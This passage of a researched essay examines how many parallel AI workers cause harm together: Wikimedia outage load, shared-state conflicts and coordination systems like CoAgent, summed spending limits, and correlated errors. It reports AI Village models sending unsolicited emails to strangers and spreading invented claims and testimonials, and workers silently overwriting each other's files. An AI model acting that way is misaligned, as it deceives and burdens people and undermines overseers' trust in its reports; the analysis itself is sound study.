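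Extra load does harm mainly by using up spare capacity. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, Wikimedia could handle the 2.8 million views his Wikipedia page received in a day. But many people also watched a long video of a 1980 debate, which filled some of Wikimedia's internet connections for about an hour and slowed pages for some readers. Bots were already using a lot of bandwidth, which left less room for the surge.

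Smaller institutions have had similar trouble. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, found that bots were disrupting many but not all online collections, and that most institutions hadn't recognized the traffic until it affected their sites. The museum platform museum-digital (2025) found that scrapers, programs that collect pages in bulk, at least serve as a free stress test, because they overload whichever pages are slowest to produce.

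### When readers held up writers

Most of those bots were gathering training data. A more recent case may involve AI agents working on tasks. In May 2026 the public query service of Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, was partly down for almost four days. At the worst point, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned answers more than 20 hours out of date, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

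The engineers' notes in Wikimedia's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) explain how reading did this:

1. Scrapers sent more queries than the database could handle.
2. The overloaded database began rejecting requests from all sides, including the updates that kept it current.
3. As it fell behind, an automatic safeguard slowed down requests to Wikidata's main site.

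The same safeguard signals bots that edit Wikidata to slow down, as Wikimedia's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) noted during an earlier overload. So programs that only read can delay other people's changes and leave other readers with old data. The engineers missed one scraper at first because they had based their limits on a sample of one request in 128. They found it four days in by examining the service's own logs. Novaknown adds that the limits had restricted legitimate users in the meantime.

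In October 2026 Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had crawled millions of its pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries, and that this might have contributed to the outage (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). OpenAI said it was analyzing the activity with Wikimedia (Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026). In their account of the outage, the engineers blame scrapers but name no company, and the service had been unstable for at least a year. The outage is therefore good evidence that reading can do this kind of harm, but much weaker evidence of how much of it AI agents caused.

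Orchestrators can avoid much of the load by fetching a page once and giving the text to every worker. For larger jobs, Wikimedia recommends downloading its bulk copies. In April 2025 a Wikipedia editor objected that there had been no public bulk copy of its media files for more than a decade. Mueller replied that bots were also scraping material that did have bulk copies.

### Purity depends on what one counts

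Whether a worker is pure depends on which parts of the world are on the list. Write view(W) for the parts that someone has decided to count. A worker whose activity changes the world from W to W′ is pure relative to that view if

view(W′) = view(W)

A wrong guess by a processor passes this test if the view contains only what programs are supposed to see, and fails it if the view includes the cache. For the refund job, lengthening the list changes the verdict in the same way:

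| What one counts | Twenty workers that only write drafts | Twenty workers that only read the web | Twenty workers that can send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's inbox | Unchanged | Unchanged | Up to twenty emails |
| Who has learned of the complaint | The AI provider | The provider and perhaps every site queried | The same as for drafts, plus anyone emailed |
| Other people's use of a website | Unchanged | Slower, if there are enough requests | Unchanged, unless the workers also browse |
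| The shop's bill | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Whether a worker counts as pure, meaning that it only computes, depends on which effects are listed as acting on the world. If the list includes every effect, no worker is pure and the distinction is useless. If it includes only changes to the inbox, a worker that publishes a customer's details in a web address counts as pure, which makes the distinction no more useful. A sensible list includes any effect that would harm someone and would remain even if the selector rejected the worker's output.

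By that standard, spending and electricity use don't undermine the comparison between sampling and acting, since both kinds of worker incur them. Logs and prompt caches matter when they contain sensitive text that outsiders can reach, and keeping accounts properly separate prevents most of that exposure. A selector that runs untested programs should be classed as an acting worker.

Read-only workers lack two of the three properties that sampling relies on. Nobody can erase what a request has disclosed, and requests that are harmless individually can overload a server together. The overload usually ends when the requests stop, though people will have lost access to the service in the meantime. Limiting traffic therefore helps protect the server, but it doesn't protect a customer whose name was in a search, because a single request is enough to disclose it.

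## Conflicts between workers that share state

The twenty workers that overspent the refund budget all checked the same balance, and none of them made a mistake. Database designers have studied this kind of failure since the 1970s, because a bank's computers also have to handle many customers at once. AI workers can fail the same way when they have *shared state*, meaning files, records or running services that more than one worker can read or change. The designers' theory still applies to these workers, but their remedies work less well because they were built for tasks that finish in milliseconds.

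### How correct steps combine badly

Suppose a customer has $100 in store credit. One worker must add $20 for a late delivery, and another must add $30 for a damaged item. Both read the balance as $100. The first writes $120, and then the second writes $130. The customer should have $150, but the $20 is lost. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) uses the same figures to illustrate this problem, called a *lost update*. Changes to code can be lost in the same way when two workers edit different functions in one file and each saves the whole file.

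A *stale read* can cause trouble even when workers write to different places. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker that reads a file of utility functions and starts writing a program that uses one of them. Meanwhile, a second worker renames that function. Each does its task correctly, but the finished program calls a function that no longer exists.

Workers can also break a *joint condition*, a rule that covers several records together. Suppose the shop limits each customer's compensation to $100 in cash and store credit combined, and a customer has already received $30 of each. One worker sees the total of $60 and pays another $40 in cash. A second worker sees the same total and adds $40 in credit. The customer has now received $140, although neither worker overwrote the other's record and each payment was within the limit when the worker checked. Berenson and colleagues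 call this *write skew*.

The condition may even depend on records that don't exist yet. In another of their examples, the jobs on a list may not total more than eight hours. Two workers each find seven hours on the list and add a one-hour job, which brings the total to nine. Each added an entry that the other would have found by searching a moment later, though neither changed an entry that the other had read.

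### How many orders there are

Two workers that take five steps each can interleave them in 252 different orders, if each worker's own steps stay in sequence. Three such workers have 756,756 possible orders, and four have about 11.7 billion. For N workers the number is

(5N)! / (5!)^N

where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

Nobody can test billions of orders, but the total overstates the danger, because order makes no difference when workers touch different things. When they share something, the risk depends largely on how long each worker waits between reading it and acting on it. In the store-credit example, suppose each worker reads the balance in its first step and writes the new balance in its fifth. Then 250 of the 252 orders lose an update, and the other two run one worker after the other. If each worker instead reads the balance in its fourth step, just before writing, 140 orders lose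 an update. If the shop's software can read the balance and add to it in a single step, no updates are lost.

These counts are not probabilities, because some orders are more likely than others. But AI workers tend to resemble the worst case. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model may reason for seconds or minutes between tool calls that take milliseconds, so other workers have plenty of time to change what it has read.

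### Serializability

A parallel run is *serializable* if it has the same outcome as running the workers one after another in some order. If one worker adds $20 to a customer's $100 balance and another adds $30, the customer ends up with $150 in either order, so a run that ends with $130 is not serializable.

To check a run, database designers look for pairs of actions by different workers on the same item, where at least one action is a write. There are three kinds of dependency:

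- **Write then read:** one worker reads what another has written.
- **Write then write:** one worker overwrites or adds to what another has written.
- **Read then write:** one worker changes something that another has already read.

In each case, the worker that acted first has to come first in any equivalent sequence. If these requirements don't contradict each other, the run is serializable. They do in the store-credit example, because the worker adding $20 and the worker adding $30 each read the balance before the other changed it, so each would have to come before the other. The test is slightly too strict, since a run can fail it and still happen to end in an acceptable state.

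Serializability prevents only the harm that comes from interleaving. If no worker checks for earlier emails, the refund job that sends twenty duplicate emails is serializable, because running the workers one after another would also send all twenty.

### A release built on a faulty version

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between two workers on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines. A faulty update had left three services on the wrong image (the packaged version of a program). One worker had to find and repair every affected service. The other had to prepare a *canary*, a copy of a service that takes a small share of live traffic before a full release. Its instructions were to copy the current image of geo, one of the three faulty services.

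| Time | What happened | What went out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The repair worker listed the services and found three on the wrong image | Nothing yet |
| 4.5 seconds | The canary worker read geo's image, which was still the wrong one | Nothing yet |
| 6.1 seconds | The canary worker created the canary with that image | The repair worker's list, which lacked the canary |
| 8.2 seconds | The repair worker corrected the three services | The canary worker's record of geo's image |

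Both workers reported success, but the canary was still on the faulty image. Running the two tasks one after the other, in either order, would have prevented this. If the repair had gone first, the canary worker would have copied a good image. If the canary had gone first, the repair worker would have found four faulty services and fixed them all. The error also stayed hidden because the canary had no running copies until the next release sent traffic to it.

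The workers never wrote to the same thing. The repair worker changed three existing services and the canary worker created a new one, so giving them separate things to write would not have prevented the conflicts. Both dependencies were read-then-write. The repair worker read the list before the canary worker added to it, and the canary worker read geo's image before the repair worker changed it. Separating them completely would also have required dividing up what they could read, but the repair worker needed to read the whole list to find every faulty service.

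Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, since each step was correct when the worker took it. That may be too strong. The repair worker's final check did list the new canary, but the worker judged it outside its task. A more careful model might have fixed it. But if the canary had appeared just after the final check, the repair worker would not have seen it.

### Taking turns and dividing the files

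Running the workers one at a time prevents all of these conflicts, provided each worker starts from the current state, but the work takes longer. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, replayed the history of AI-written pull requests in 97 software projects. Handling the requests in a single queue would have made the work take 167% longer in the median project. Delaying only those that a model predicted would change the same files would have avoided 91.7% of the overlaps and made the work take 65% longer. Avoiding overlaps doesn't prevent every conflict, because requests that change different files can also be incompatible.

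Another arrangement lets all the workers run at once but gives each one its own files. This helps when the job divides neatly. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), a manager model assigned separate files to workers in a shared folder and told them not to interfere with each other. On Commit0-Lite, where workers write software libraries and the existing files show how the parts depend on each other, this raised the score from 53.1 for a single worker to 56.1. On PaperBench, where workers reproduce research papers and have to devise the structure themselves, it lowered the score from 57.2 to 55.5.

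Workers may also ignore the boundaries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, found that workers frequently broke such instructions and silently overwrote each other's work. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, ran a smaller test that named the forbidden files and saw no violations in five runs with Claude Opus 4.8. A program that blocks writes to other workers' files would enforce the boundaries, but it wouldn't prevent stale reads.

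The way the work is divided may itself be wrong. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) studied a change to Django, a toolkit for building websites. One worker removed an outdated option from a central component, and three others then updated the code that used it. The plan gave each of the three its own section, but two of them needed to change the same test file. One worker's section also used stored data that the first worker had deleted, which nobody had foreseen. That worker failed even though it started after the deletion, because the plan specified the order of the tasks but not what each one relied on.

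Even a complete list of each worker's changes does not reliably show which changes will conflict. Subramanian and colleagues found 167 pairs of pull requests with conflicting text, and 79 of those pairs had no changed file in common. A pull request lists what changed since its own starting point, whereas a merge compares both branches with their last common ancestor, so it also picks up older changes that one branch inherited from the main project. The researchers were able to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly, so the extra conflicts in those pairs came from the branches' histories and not from the new edits.

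A better planner would avoid only some of these mistakes. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) argue that people often can't identify conflicts in advance, because workers discover what they need while running. The repair worker, for example, learned which services to change only by listing them. Workers may also compete for things that no file plan covers, such as memory or a shared allowance of tool calls. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest matching the degree of separation to the job. Workers with unrelated tasks would get exclusive resources, while workers building one product would get separate branches and regularly exchange intermediate results.

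### Separate worktrees and a merge

Many programming teams now give each worker a *worktree*, a separate working folder managed by the version-control program git. The worktrees share the project's history, but each worker's unfinished edits stay in its own folder. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), the main benefit is that conflicts appear at the merge, where standard tools can detect them, instead of silently corrupting the work in progress.

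The workers' edits have to be merged. If each worker copies its files back instead, the last copy erases the others, which is another lost update. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that runs several coding workers and compares three versions of each file: the worker's version, the current one, and the one the worker started from. It can then combine edits to different lines and flag edits to the same lines. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merges for more than 107,000 pull requests from AI workers and found conflicting text in 27.67% of them.

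Workers' changes can merge without a conflict and still produce broken code. In an experiment by Muku, one worker changed an invoice field from "amount", in dollars, to "amountCents", in whole cents. Another worker, in its own worktree, wrote code that added up invoices using the old field. Git merged the edits without a conflict because they were in different files, and the result was broken in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8. A warning that a teammate might be editing the file didn't help in any of the 15 runs. When a planner told the second worker about the new field beforehand and merged the first worker's change first, all 15 runs succeeded, as did three of five with the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5.

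The experiment doesn't show that a precise warning would have failed, because its warnings were deliberately vague while the plan stated exactly what would change. The planner also relied on people to list which files each task would change and which parts of the code it depended on, and workers often discover this only while doing the task.

The same mismatch could have occurred if both workers had only returned text for someone else to combine, so divided work can produce incompatible results even when the workers have no side effects. But if the edits are still in worktrees, a program can test the combination before it goes live. *Aegis OS* runs such a check before it accepts a worker's changes, and the check can catch a renamed function that another worker's code still calls by its old name.

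Messages between workers don't reliably prevent such mismatches. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of workers two related features to build in separate copies of a project. Pairs using the leading models of 2025 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one worker building both features. Letting the pairs exchange messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise success. In one case, two workers agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

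Newer results on the same test are better, and they depend heavily on how the workers coordinate. *Relic* (2026) compares three arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 pairs of features. Two workers without the Relic system completed 13 of the pairs, a single worker completed 26, and two workers using Relic completed 28. Because the model was the same, better coordination accounts for the difference between the two-worker results. Relic's lead over the single worker is too small to mean much.

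Studies disagree on whether worktrees improve results. Geng and Neubig found that worktrees raised the PaperBench score to 63.3, well above both the single worker and the shared folder, but the work took about 15% longer than with one worker. On Commit0-Lite, it took more than twice as long. The workers ran in parallel, but their changes had to pass tests and be merged one at a time. Liu and colleagues, using a newer model on Commit0-Lite, found that workers with worktrees scored 63.8, while a single worker scored 66.4.

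Worktrees would not have prevented the canary problem. If each worker had started from a copy of the original cluster, the canary worker would still have read the faulty image, and the two sets of changes would have merged cleanly. People also usually can't copy a live cluster, or another company's service, and merge the copies later.

Some kinds of data, known as conflict-free replicated data types, merge automatically and give the same result in any order, such as a counter that only adds. But Yang and colleagues argue that copies can agree on a result that isn't acceptable. In the compensation example, both $40 payments would merge correctly into a total of $140, which is over the limit.

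### Locks and optimistic checks

A *lock* limits what other workers can do with an item while one worker is using it. Several workers can hold read locks on the same item, but changing it requires a write lock, which excludes everyone else. In *two-phase locking*, a worker takes no new locks after releasing one. Berenson and colleagues restate the classic theorem that this guarantees a serializable run, as long as workers lock everything they read or write. Searches need locks too, so a worker that lists all services has to lock the list against additions.

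Locks suit short tasks. A database transaction may hold one for milliseconds, but an AI worker may hold it for minutes while the model reasons. Workers also read widely before they act, so they hold many locks. Lyu and colleagues replayed the canary case with two-phase locking. Both workers began by taking read locks, and then each needed to change something the other had locked. After about 16 seconds they reached a *deadlock*, in which neither could continue. The software canceled the canary worker's progress and restarted it. The run ended correctly but took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 for running the workers in sequence.

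*Optimistic control* lets workers proceed without locks and checks for conflicts before making their changes final, or *committing* them. If a worker has read something that another worker has since changed, it has to start over. In the canary case, the canary worker had read the whole cluster, so each of the three repairs invalidated its work. It discarded about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds. Optimistic control also normally keeps a worker's changes in a private buffer until the check, which isn't possible if the changes take effect immediately on a live system.

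A weaker check saves some of this work but misses some conflicts. In *snapshot isolation*, each worker reads from a fixed copy of the data, and the software rejects its changes only if another worker has meanwhile changed the same records. Berenson and colleagues show that this prevents lost updates, but that workers can still jointly break a condition that involves several records. A worker that only reads data and passes on what it found may escape the check. In tests with the model GPT-4o, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) traced stale reads in 3% of the sessions on one task to such workers. It recommends locks where a wasted model run would be a greater loss than the collaboration that locking prevents.

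Optimistic checks work better when a conflict doesn't force the worker to start over. In Liu and colleagues' system, STORM, workers share one folder and every file has a version number. When a worker tries to save a file, STORM uses these numbers to check whether any file the worker has read has since changed. If one has, STORM rejects the save and shows the worker the differences so that it can revise its edit. On Commit0-Lite with Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM scored 82.5, well above both worktrees and a single worker. With two other models, it also beat worktrees, but its average score per project was slightly below a single worker's.

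STORM's rule would probably not have caught the canary problem. When the canary worker created the canary, geo's image had not changed yet, so the check would have passed. When the repair worker made its corrections, nothing on its original list had changed either, and it had never read the canary, which was a new service. To catch this, the check would have to treat the list itself as something the repair worker had read.

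### A fixed order, notifications and undo

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, which runs between the workers and the systems they act on. It ranks the workers before the run begins. They run at the same time, but the result should be the same as if they had run one at a time in rank order, lowest first. When a worker reads, it sees changes by lower-ranked workers but not by higher-ranked ones. CoAgent does this with saved copies or recorded results where it can, and otherwise by temporarily undoing the higher-ranked workers' changes.

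If a worker earlier in the ranking changes something that a later worker has already read, CoAgent notifies the later worker of the new value. That worker decides whether the change matters to its task and, if so, repairs only the steps that depended on the old value. In the canary case, the repair worker ranked first, so its list correctly left out the canary. When the repair worker corrected geo's image, CoAgent notified the canary worker, which changed the canary's image and kept everything else. The correction took 6.4 seconds, and the whole run took 32.8 seconds, only a second longer than with no coordination.

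Notifications have to go in only one direction. Suppose one worker must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. If each is notified of the other's changes, every new value makes the other worker recalculate, and they never finish. If the workers have fixed ranks and only the lower-ranked one is notified, the first worker sets x once, and the second sets y to half of x and stops.

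Changes can also arrive in the wrong order, and how CoAgent handles this depends on the kind of write. A *blind write* sets a value regardless of the old one, such as setting a price to $12, while a *read-modify-write* calculates the new value from the old one, such as taking 10% off. If a higher-ranked worker has already set the price to $12 when a lower-ranked worker's blind write of $10 arrives, CoAgent can leave the price at $12, because applying the two writes in rank order would have given the same result.

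When read-modify-writes arrive out of rank order, CoAgent has to redo the calculation. Suppose the price is $100, the lower-ranked worker adds $20 and the higher-ranked one takes 10% off. In rank order, the price should end at $108. If the discount arrives first, the price drops to $90, and adding $20 would give $110, so CoAgent undoes the discount, adds the $20 and applies the discount again.

In CoAgent, every tool that changes something needs an undo action, registered before anyone uses the tool. Before acting, the tool saves whatever the undo will need, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. Emails and payments can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them until all lower-ranked workers have committed. Atomix, another system for workers that use tools, also tracks progress before it lets actions take effect.

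Lyu and colleagues tested these methods on ten workloads, five each from a set of office tasks and a set of cloud-repair tasks. They paired each task with a second one designed to conflict with it, and ran every pair ten times with each method, using the model DeepSeek v4 flash.

| Method | Speed compared with running in sequence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
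| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic retry | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Within 5% of the correctness of running in sequence, with 1.15 times the tokens |

CoAgent kept most of the speed of uncoordinated work and nearly all the correctness of sequential work. The researchers chose tasks that would cause conflicts, so the 13% doesn't measure how often uncoordinated workers fail in ordinary use. Every workload had two workers, so the results don't show how CoAgent would perform with twenty, when one change may trigger many notifications.

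### What CoAgent assumes

CoAgent's guarantee holds only if each worker can do its task correctly alone, in whatever order the tasks run. Workers must also act only through registered tools that declare everything they read and write, which is hard to ensure because a command line can reach almost anything. According to Lyu and colleagues, an earlier system, S-Bus, tried to reconstruct what workers had read from their network traffic and missed 74% of reads in one set of coding tasks.

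Their solution is a separate model that examines the system without changing it and builds tools with declared effects when workers ask for them. It built 25 tools over 71 cloud-repair tasks. Workers with these tools completed 63 tasks, at lower cost than a worker with only a command line, which completed 45. The researchers attribute the gain to the tools' guidance about likely faults, so the result is evidence that building such tools is practical, but it does not test conflict control.

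A worker that receives a notification must also judge whether it matters. In 5 of the 100 trials with CoAgent, the worker got this wrong. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often, but as long as workers can make it, a correct result is likely rather than certain.

The guarantee covers peer agents (workers with separate tasks) and explicitly excludes workers started by one parent. This matters for fan-out because an orchestrator often divides a job into parts that depend on each other. If one worker designs a database and another writes a program for it, running the second worker first may make no sense. CoAgent assumes any order is acceptable, so before using it on such a job, someone would have to work out which parts must come before others.

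Mraz and colleagues studied this situation in the Django example, with a planner and its own workers. Running the tasks in sequence worked. Running them in parallel while respecting the planned order cut the time by about 40% but gave incorrect results. Given the failed plan, the planner found the missing dependencies and produced a new plan that gave correct results and ran 1.23 times as fast as the sequential version. The study tested a single task with a hand-written initial plan and five runs per setup, so the exact speeds may not carry over to other jobs.

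The planner found the dependencies only because a run had failed, so this method suits work that the team can discard and redo.

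## Permitted actions and correlated errors that add up

If 200 workers each serve a different customer, they can together do serious damage to the shop, even if each one stays within its permissions. A system like CoAgent might not prevent this, because the workers may never touch the same record and so would create no conflicts for it to put in order.

### Limits on each worker

Suppose the shop lets each worker pay up to $100 in refunds without asking anyone. Then 200 workers can pay out up to $20,000 in total. In general, N workers with a limit of L each can spend N × L, so someone who doubles N to finish the job sooner also doubles the possible loss, without changing any worker's permissions.

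The total is harder to see when workers can start other workers. If each of the 200 workers starts ten helpers, and every helper has its own $100 limit, the group can spend $220,000. To prevent this, each helper's spending has to count against the limit of the worker that started it.

The shop could instead divide a fixed total in advance, such as $500 split into $25 for each of 20 workers. This caps the total, but no worker can then pay a $40 refund, even if the other nineteen have nothing to pay out.

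### The AI Village emails

In December 2025, a group of AI workers imposed on the patience of strangers, which is harder to measure than money. The workers were part of AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage in which AI models, each with its own computer and email account, pursue a shared goal in public. On December 22, the organizers asked ten models to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. They recommended "pursuing many different directions in parallel" so that the models wouldn't all attempt the same thing.

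According to the project's own account, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the models sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and 31 on the second, and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 and 12. Another Claude model wrote the account, which warns of possible inaccuracies, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the complaints are clearer. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop," and the programmer Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people was not a kindness.

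In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) traced another email through the project's logs. On Christmas Day, Opus wrote to three well-known programmers within half an hour. The third was Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, whose address Opus had found in the public record of a code change. Pike responded with a furious post.

This is only partly a case of small harms adding up. Pike was angry about a single email, and Haiku sent dozens by itself, so neither the anger nor the volume required parallel workers. Running ten models at once did increase the number of emails. The advice to spread out reduced the risk of duplicates, the main problem in the refund job, but it also encouraged the models to contact more strangers.

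The models also had a running total, which the refund workers lacked. They shared a group chat, kept tracking spreadsheets and checked that each email had gone out. But their goal was to make the total as high as possible, and nobody had set a maximum.

Willison objected that the emails went to real people without human review. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that the models needed contact with the real world so researchers could see how well they handled real tasks. He thought the emails had wasted little of people's time, but the team told the models to stop sending unsolicited ones.

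### One worker's mistake as another's premise

Workers can also spread a mistake. Suppose a refund worker misreads the policy and writes in the shop's shared notes that shipping costs are refundable. If 50 other workers read the note and each refunds $10 of shipping, the shop loses $500. Checking whether the note has changed would catch a stale read, but it would not help here because the note was wrong from the start. Rejecting the first worker's result would also leave the note in place.

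AI Village had a case like this before the Christmas emails. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how several Claude models promoted a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned it down in separate replies to two of them. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the group that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The other models adopted the claim and exaggerated it in dozens of emails. Eventually Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although its own memory file recorded the rejection.

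The models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, across this project and another. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Sonnet's claim explains why several models told similar stories about Heifer, but the models also made things up without such a claim. Their emails about the other project, a puzzle game, soon contained invented users and testimonials, although no model had started a false rumor about it.

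In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how different arrangements of workers affect errors. They compared a single worker with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, and the teams in the main comparison had at most four workers. In the independent teams, workers did not communicate, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralized teams, an orchestrator checked the workers' answers before combining them.

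Their best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. The single worker failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as a single worker.

The two figures are estimates, based on the text the workers produced, of how much extra work resulted from coordination failures. This makes the 17.2 hard to interpret, since the independent workers did not coordinate and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. The plain success rates show a much smaller difference:

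| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures compared with a single worker |
|---|---|---|
| Single worker | 46.6% | 1 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 1.18 times |
| Centralized team | 46.3% | 1.01 times |

Kim and colleagues estimate this kind of amplification at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the larger error-amplification measure had no significant effect of its own on success. They found that teams with some form of checking made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single worker, while independent teams made 4.6% more. But centralized teams, which use checking, took nearly four times as many turns as a single worker and completed about the same share of tasks.

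*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares these figures with a theorem. Suppose n workers do separate parts of a job, each goes wrong independently with probability p, and any uncorrected error spoils the whole job. The chance of failure is then at most np. A team of four would therefore fail at most four times as often as one worker, which is another sign that the 17.2 figure doesn't measure how often teams fail.

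The workers in Kim and colleagues' study did have tools. Depending on the task, they searched company filings, planned moves in Minecraft, or edited files and ran commands in isolated test environments. None of these actions affected a customer or a live service, so the study measured wrong answers, not damage. An orchestrator that corrects answers before combining them can't recall a refund that a worker has already sent.

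### A hundred errors at once

Workers can also make the same mistake without any contact. Suppose there are two groups of 100 workers, and each worker has a 1% chance of paying a refund it shouldn't. In the first group, the errors are independent. In the second, either all the workers are wrong or none are, perhaps because they all misread the same unusual sentence in the policy.

| | Independent errors | Errors always together |
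|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of at least ten | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance of 100 | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If every pair of workers has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the total number of errors is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is the square root of the variance. For 100 workers with a 1% error rate, it is about 1 when ρ = 0, 3.3 when ρ = 0.1 and 10 when ρ = 1. In a large group, even a weak correlation between pairs therefore makes the total vary much more.

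Correlation does the most harm when the shop can cope with a few errors but not with many at once. If each wrong refund costs $40 and the shop can afford any number of them, both groups cost the same on average. If a single error would be a disaster, such as deleting the only customer database, the correlated group is safer because it has a 99% chance of making no errors.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often workers fail together in 18,000 tasks where one worker handed its output to another. They used fixed rules, rather than a model, to judge whether each worker had failed. When both workers used the same model, one failed 39% of the time and the other 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed in 36.3%. In 90% of the tasks where at least one worker failed, both did.

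Some of that overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad output makes the next worker's job harder. But the overlap was still over 80% when workers with the same model received the task separately and never saw each other's output. Using a different model for one worker reduced the correlation, but choosing that model from a different company did not reliably reduce it further.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that different programs written by one AI model also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 81 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even though each pair was written in two different programming languages.

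It is less clear whether better models will reduce this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. The study of AI-written code found that stronger models had more distinct failures. The two studies measured different things, since two models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer.

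These measurements may overstate how often workers with different tasks fail together. Most come from giving several workers the same task, and some tasks are hard for everyone, so workers can fail together without sharing a blind spot. Two hundred refund workers have different customers, but they all read the same policy, and if its wording misleads the model in one case, it may mislead it in every case. A shared goal can have a similar effect on different models. At least five of the ten models in AI Village, from three companies, ended up sending unsolicited email.

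When pure workers generate samples, correlation wastes attempts without adding damage. The 100 attempts with a 5% success rate, which together had a 99.4% chance of at least one success, have only a 5% chance if they all succeed or fail together. Ninety-nine of the attempts then add nothing, but the selector still releases only one result. Correlation even reduces the danger from a selector that favors a flaw found in 1% of attempts. If all 100 attempts share the flaw or none do, the chance of keeping a flawed result falls from 63% to 1%. Acting workers that share a mistake, by contrast, may issue 100 wrong refunds.

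### Harmless alone and harmful together

In the examples so far, the combined harm was mostly a larger amount of something already undesirable in small amounts. Actions can also be harmful in combination when none of them is harmful alone. Suppose one worker can read customers' home addresses but cannot publish anything, while another can publish web pages but cannot read the addresses. If they can exchange messages, together they can publish the addresses.

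Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. If a forbidden outcome requires two capabilities at once, two workers that each have one of them are safe separately but unsafe together. Spera keeps the mathematics simple and acknowledges that security specialists have studied such combinations for decades. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe on every input alone but can become unsafe when they exchange messages.

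These proofs show that approving each worker separately can't guarantee a safe group, but they don't measure how often groups go wrong. Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that used several tools, and 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier result. The structure such failures require is therefore common, but most of these steps were presumably harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

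Researchers in robotics call the harmful cases *joint negative side effects*. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give the example of warehouse robots that carry large shelves. One robot in a narrow corridor inconveniences nobody, but several at once block the corridor for workers. Each robot plans its own route well but has no information about the combined effect.

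Their remedy is a central monitor that works in four steps:

1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task.
2. The monitor calculates a penalty for the combined plan.
3. It estimates how much each robot could have reduced that penalty, for example by carrying a smaller shelf, and divides the penalty accordingly.
4. The robots plan again, still putting their tasks first but avoiding their share of the penalty where they can.

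In a test with two real robots, the share of harmful situations fell from about 40% to 10%. In simulations with 25 robots, some harm could remain even after every robot had replanned, because a robot sometimes couldn't do its task optimally without causing harm. The method also assumes that the monitor already knows which combinations are harmful. That is reasonable for a blocked corridor, but nobody could list every harmful combination of emails, payments and web pages in advance.

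### What a shared budget can bound

The shop can limit refunds for the whole group. If every refund has to pass through a shared counter capped at $500, the workers can't pay out more than that in total, however many there are and however correlated their errors are. This fully answers the summation argument for quantities that software can count.

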